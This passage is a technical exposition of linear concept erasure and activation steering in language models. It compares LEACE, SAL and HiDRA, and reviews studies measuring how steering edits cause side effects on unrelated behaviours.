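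This difference fixes the problem in the earlier example, where a harmful and a helpful direction overlapped by 0.3. Removing exactly the harmful direction reduced the helpful readout by 9%, because the harmful readout included part of the helpful concept. Suppose the two coefficients vary independently and the label depends only on the harmful one. Then the helpful concept doesn't affect the readout along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so LEACE leaves the helpful coefficient unchanged. It sets the harmful coefficient to its average value instead of zero, which is enough to hide the label.

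When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, no linear readout can avoid all interference. But among linear readouts that respond equally strongly to $\delta$, the one LEACE uses has the smallest variance, so it picks up the least interference on average.

If interference were equally strong in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ would point the same way as $\delta$, and LEACE would subtract the same amount as ordinary removal (apart from its treatment of the average). Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *MidSteer*, showing that ordinary removal is the special case of LEACE for representations with zero mean and identity covariance. They also show that subtracting twice as much reverses a concept with the least possible change. By the same argument, adding the LEACE term instead of subtracting it boosts a concept in a way that accounts for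 covariance.

A similar correction exists for steering by addition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure the side effect of moving a representation from $h$ to $x$ by

$$(x-h)^{T}M(x-h).$$

The matrix $M$ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues use the average of $hh^{T}$ over ordinary text. If $h = \sum_i c_i w_i$, this average contains a term $c_i c_j w_i w_j^{T}$ for each pair of concepts, so it includes their tendency to occur together. It also counts concepts that are always present, which a covariance matrix would leave out. They reject an alternative based on a sparse autoencoder because it drops the pairwise terms and so treats the concepts as independent.

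In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. This is limited support for the matrix, because any measure of an edit's size would probably rise as accuracy fell. A better test would compare edits of the same length.

### Does the correction reduce side effects?

The best evidence comes from removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. *LEACE* applies its method at every layer in turn and compares it with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which doesn't adjust for correlations. A control removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table shows the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

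| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the covariance matrix. Removing random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the damage depends on which directions an edit removes, not just how many.

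Some of the damage from LEACE is intended, because a model that can't use parts of speech should predict text less well. But in three of the four Pythia models, LEACE left the error above 2.66 bits, the error from guessing tokens by their overall frequencies and ignoring the context.

The covariance matrix also has to be estimated, and for a representation with 4,096 entries it has about 8.4 million distinct values. The experiment used about four million tokens of text to fit the edits.

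### What a covariance matrix cannot repair

You can't tell from a covariance matrix whether a concept should be removed. Someone has to judge whether the benefit is worth the harm to other tasks. In another test, LEACE removed information about gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. This information helps a classifier predict a person's profession, but it also makes the classifier better at recognising some professions in one gender than in the other. Removing it reduced accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced a measure of the gap between genders from 0.198 to 0.084.

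Removing a concept with a linear edit $P$ requires $P\delta = 0$, but keeping it for another task requires $P\delta = \delta$. No single edit can do both unless $\delta$ is zero, so the edit must vary by task or input.

A compromise is possible when the harmful concept and the second task have different directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a method that removes a concept's linear information while preserving the covariance between the representation and a task label. This protects a helpful concept that is correlated with the harmful one, but someone has to specify the task in advance.

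LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Suppose that among nurses, a readout is on average 1 higher for women than for men, and among surgeons it is 1 lower. With equal numbers in all four groups, women and men have the same overall average, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But anyone who knows a person's profession can still use the readout to predict their gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each class of a task.

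A non-linear function can distinguish two groups even when their average coefficients match. If a coefficient is always 0 in one group and equally often 1 and −1 in the other, both groups average zero, but the absolute value is always 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they could still use the concept.

### A theory of random side effects

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of steering in which the side effects are random. Its main result is that, as the strength $r$ of the added vectors increases, alignment with the chosen behaviour initially improves in proportion to $r$, while helpfulness on unrelated questions falls in proportion to $r^2$. A weak edit should therefore improve alignment more than it reduces helpfulness.

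The theory makes three assumptions about the final layer:

1. The length of the change there is proportional to $r$.
2. For questions about the chosen behaviour, the change separates the vectors of good answers from those of bad ones by at least some margin.
3. For unrelated questions, the change has random inner products with the vectors of the most probable answers.

The first two assumptions give the result for alignment. Score each good answer 1 and each bad answer −1, and let $B_0$ be the average score before steering. The average after steering is then at least

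$$\tanh(kr + \text{arctanh}\,B_0),$$

where $k$ depends on the margin and on how strongly the edit reaches the final layer. This bound rises almost linearly at first and then levels off towards 1.

The third assumption is the one that resembles a noise model of interference. Its role is easiest to see from the probability of a correct answer. If this is $P_0$ before steering, and the score of wrong answer $i$ changes by $x_i$ relative to that of the correct answer, the new probability is

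$$\frac{P_0}{P_0 + \sum_i P_i e^{x_i}}.$$

For small changes $x_i$, $e^{x_i}$ is about $1 + x_i + x_i^2/2$. If the changes are random with mean zero, the linear terms cancel, leaving the squares, so the loss is quadratic. If steering systematically favours wrong answers, the linear terms do not cancel.

Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 70%, and there are enough wrong answers for normally distributed changes to average out. We can compare changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 to a shift of 0.2 in favour of every wrong answer, first at these strengths and then at double.

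| Change in the scores | Probability at the first strength | Probability at double strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mean zero | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Same shift for all wrong answers | 65.6% | 61.0% |

The systematic shift does about ten times as much damage at the first steering strength. The prediction that gentle steering does little damage therefore depends on the side effects having no preferred direction.

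Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. They took the ten most probable answers to each question, which usually made up over 90% of the total probability, and measured how much each answer's score changed relative to the correct answer's. The changes were roughly normal, and their standard deviation grew in proportion to the strength of the added direction. Accuracy fell along a roughly parabolic curve on multiple-choice questions in law, genetics and computer science, and in a coding test.

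These results support the bell-shaped distribution and the quadratic loss better than they support independence. The histograms pool answers from many questions, so they don't show whether the errors within one question are correlated. Pooling could also hide a systematic loss in one subject if there was a gain in another. The measured noise implied a value of 0.1 to 0.4 for the parameter that controls the loss, while curves fitted to the models' accuracy gave 0.33 to 0.66. These ranges barely overlap, and the discrepancy is larger for the loss itself, which depends on the parameter's square, although Wolf and colleagues consider the estimates consistent.

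The guarantee is fairly weak. It holds with probability $1 - 2/T$, where $T$ is the number of answers treated as probable. With ten such answers, the probability is 80%.

### Measured side effects are systematic

Later measurements agree with Wolf and colleagues that stronger steering usually does more damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma 2 models and found that they generally grew as steering became more effective. However, some weak edits improved performance on measures unrelated to the target. Noise with mean zero should make performance slightly worse in either direction, so these improvements suggest a systematic effect if they aren't chance. No method of editing representations had a better overall trade-off than prompting.

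The clearest evidence that the side effects of steering are not random comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues' *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and thoroughness, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could steer, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A separate language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

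Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007. Independent errors in an estimated direction would act much like a random direction, so they are far too weak to explain these side effects. Most of the side effects must come from something systematic in the directions.

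A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to longer ones with more explanation and initiative, explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects. The side effects had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. Random errors could also produce similar changes if the model's behaviours were closely linked, but in answers without steering, the main pattern explained only 8.6 to 10% of the variance.

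Simple overlap between directions doesn't explain the results either. Adding direction $w_A$ changes the readout along $w_B$ by $\langle w_A, w_B\rangle$, the same amount by which adding $w_B$ changes the readout along $w_A$. Yet among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

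A covariance matrix can't produce this pattern. With LEACE's readout, the effect of $A$ on $B$ and the effect of $B$ on $A$ each equal $\langle w_A, \Sigma^{-1}w_B\rangle$ divided by a positive number, so they have the same sign. Consistent with this, even the best of several measures of similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change travels through the later layers. They used only text generated without steering to learn a map from the edited layer to a later one and to train linear probes for the behaviours at that later layer. Their method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68 to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

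### Training for almost orthogonal concepts

Another approach is to change the model so that its concepts interfere less. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in two steps. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions on mathematical problems, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between directions. They then fixed the directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, and trained the rest of the model with it in place. The autoencoder used at most 20 directions at each token.

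To test whether the penalty made edits more precise, researchers found directions for 12 men's names and swapped one name for another inside the model as it solved math problems. An ideal swap changes only the name. They tried every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 swaps. The correct new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same.

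Two other measures compared the edited answers with the originals. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution of active directions changed, with zero meaning no change.

| Penalty weight | ROUGE-L recall | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
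| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the best results, but the improvement over no penalty was small, and the two weaker penalties made both measures worse. The confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the swaps reuse the same 30 problems and each penalty had only one trained model. The stable accuracy is also weak evidence about side effects on reasoning, since the person's name in a problem doesn't affect the answer.

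Miller and colleagues also prove a bound on the side effects of an edit. For $n$ directions of length 1 with a mean squared overlap of $\bar\mu$, adding an amount $\eta$ of one concept contributes a term proportional to

$$\eta^2(n-1)\bar\mu$$

on average over the choice of concept. This term requires no independence assumption. It allows for the worst alignment between the errors and the output, like the shift of 0.5 in the example with 100 benign concepts. The bound has a second term for interference that was there before the edit. To simplify that term, Miller and colleagues assume that the active concepts are chosen at random and that their coefficients are independent with mean zero.

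However, even the best arrangement of 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a mean squared overlap only 3.5% lower than that of random directions. The penalty can therefore remove the unusually large overlaps that training creates, but it can't make the concept directions much more orthogonal than random ones.

The experiment uses a penalty to make the overlaps between a model's concept directions more like the random ones that the independence assumption describes, so it doesn't confirm the assumption for ordinary language models. Without the penalty, the overlaps were larger, which is evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce such an arrangement by itself. The penalty also acts only on the directions, so concepts can still tend to occur together.

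### Steering through a random projection

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* introduces HiDRA, a method meant to find differences that an average direction misses. HiDRA multiplies a representation by a matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers to produce a longer vector, then applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive entries unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive number $q$. It computes the average difference between two classes in this larger space, adds that difference to the longer vector, and maps the result back to the original space.

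A leaky ReLU turns a difference in variance into a difference in mean. Suppose a coefficient is normally distributed with mean zero in both classes, and its standard deviation is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The means are equal, so ordinary steering, which adds the difference between them, adds nothing. But the average absolute value is 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second. A leaky ReLU's output is a weighted sum of its input and the input's absolute value, so its average also differs between the classes.

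The effect of the edit also depends on the input. Adding 1 to a positive entry in the larger space raises the original entry by 1, but adding 1 to an entry below $-1$ raises the original by $1/q$, because the inverse of the leaky ReLU divides negative values by $q$.

HiDRA's main theorem relies on the Gaussian model described earlier, with independent coefficients within each class. It shows that the larger space contains an extra signal whose squared size is at least

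$$(1-q)^2\left(\frac{\kappa^2}{8}\,\Delta^2 - \frac14\lVert m\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the classes in total variance, summed over all concepts, $m$ is the difference between their average representations, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The bound is useful only if the first term is larger than the second, so it is most informative when $m$, the difference that ordinary steering uses, is small. It can also be uninformative if some concepts vary more in the first class and others in the second, because these differences can cancel in $\Delta$.

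The independence assumption simplifies the proof but isn't necessary for the method. For example, suppose two concepts with orthogonal directions each have a coefficient of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the coefficients always agree in one class and always disagree in the other. Each coefficient has the same average and variance in both classes, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet a random entry of the larger vector combines the two coefficients, and its average absolute value usually differs between the classes. HiDRA could therefore use the dependence between concepts that its theory leaves out.

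Better steering with HiDRA would not show that concepts are independent or that interference is Gaussian. The matrix $A$, which the researchers generate themselves, is the only part of the method that is certain to be random.
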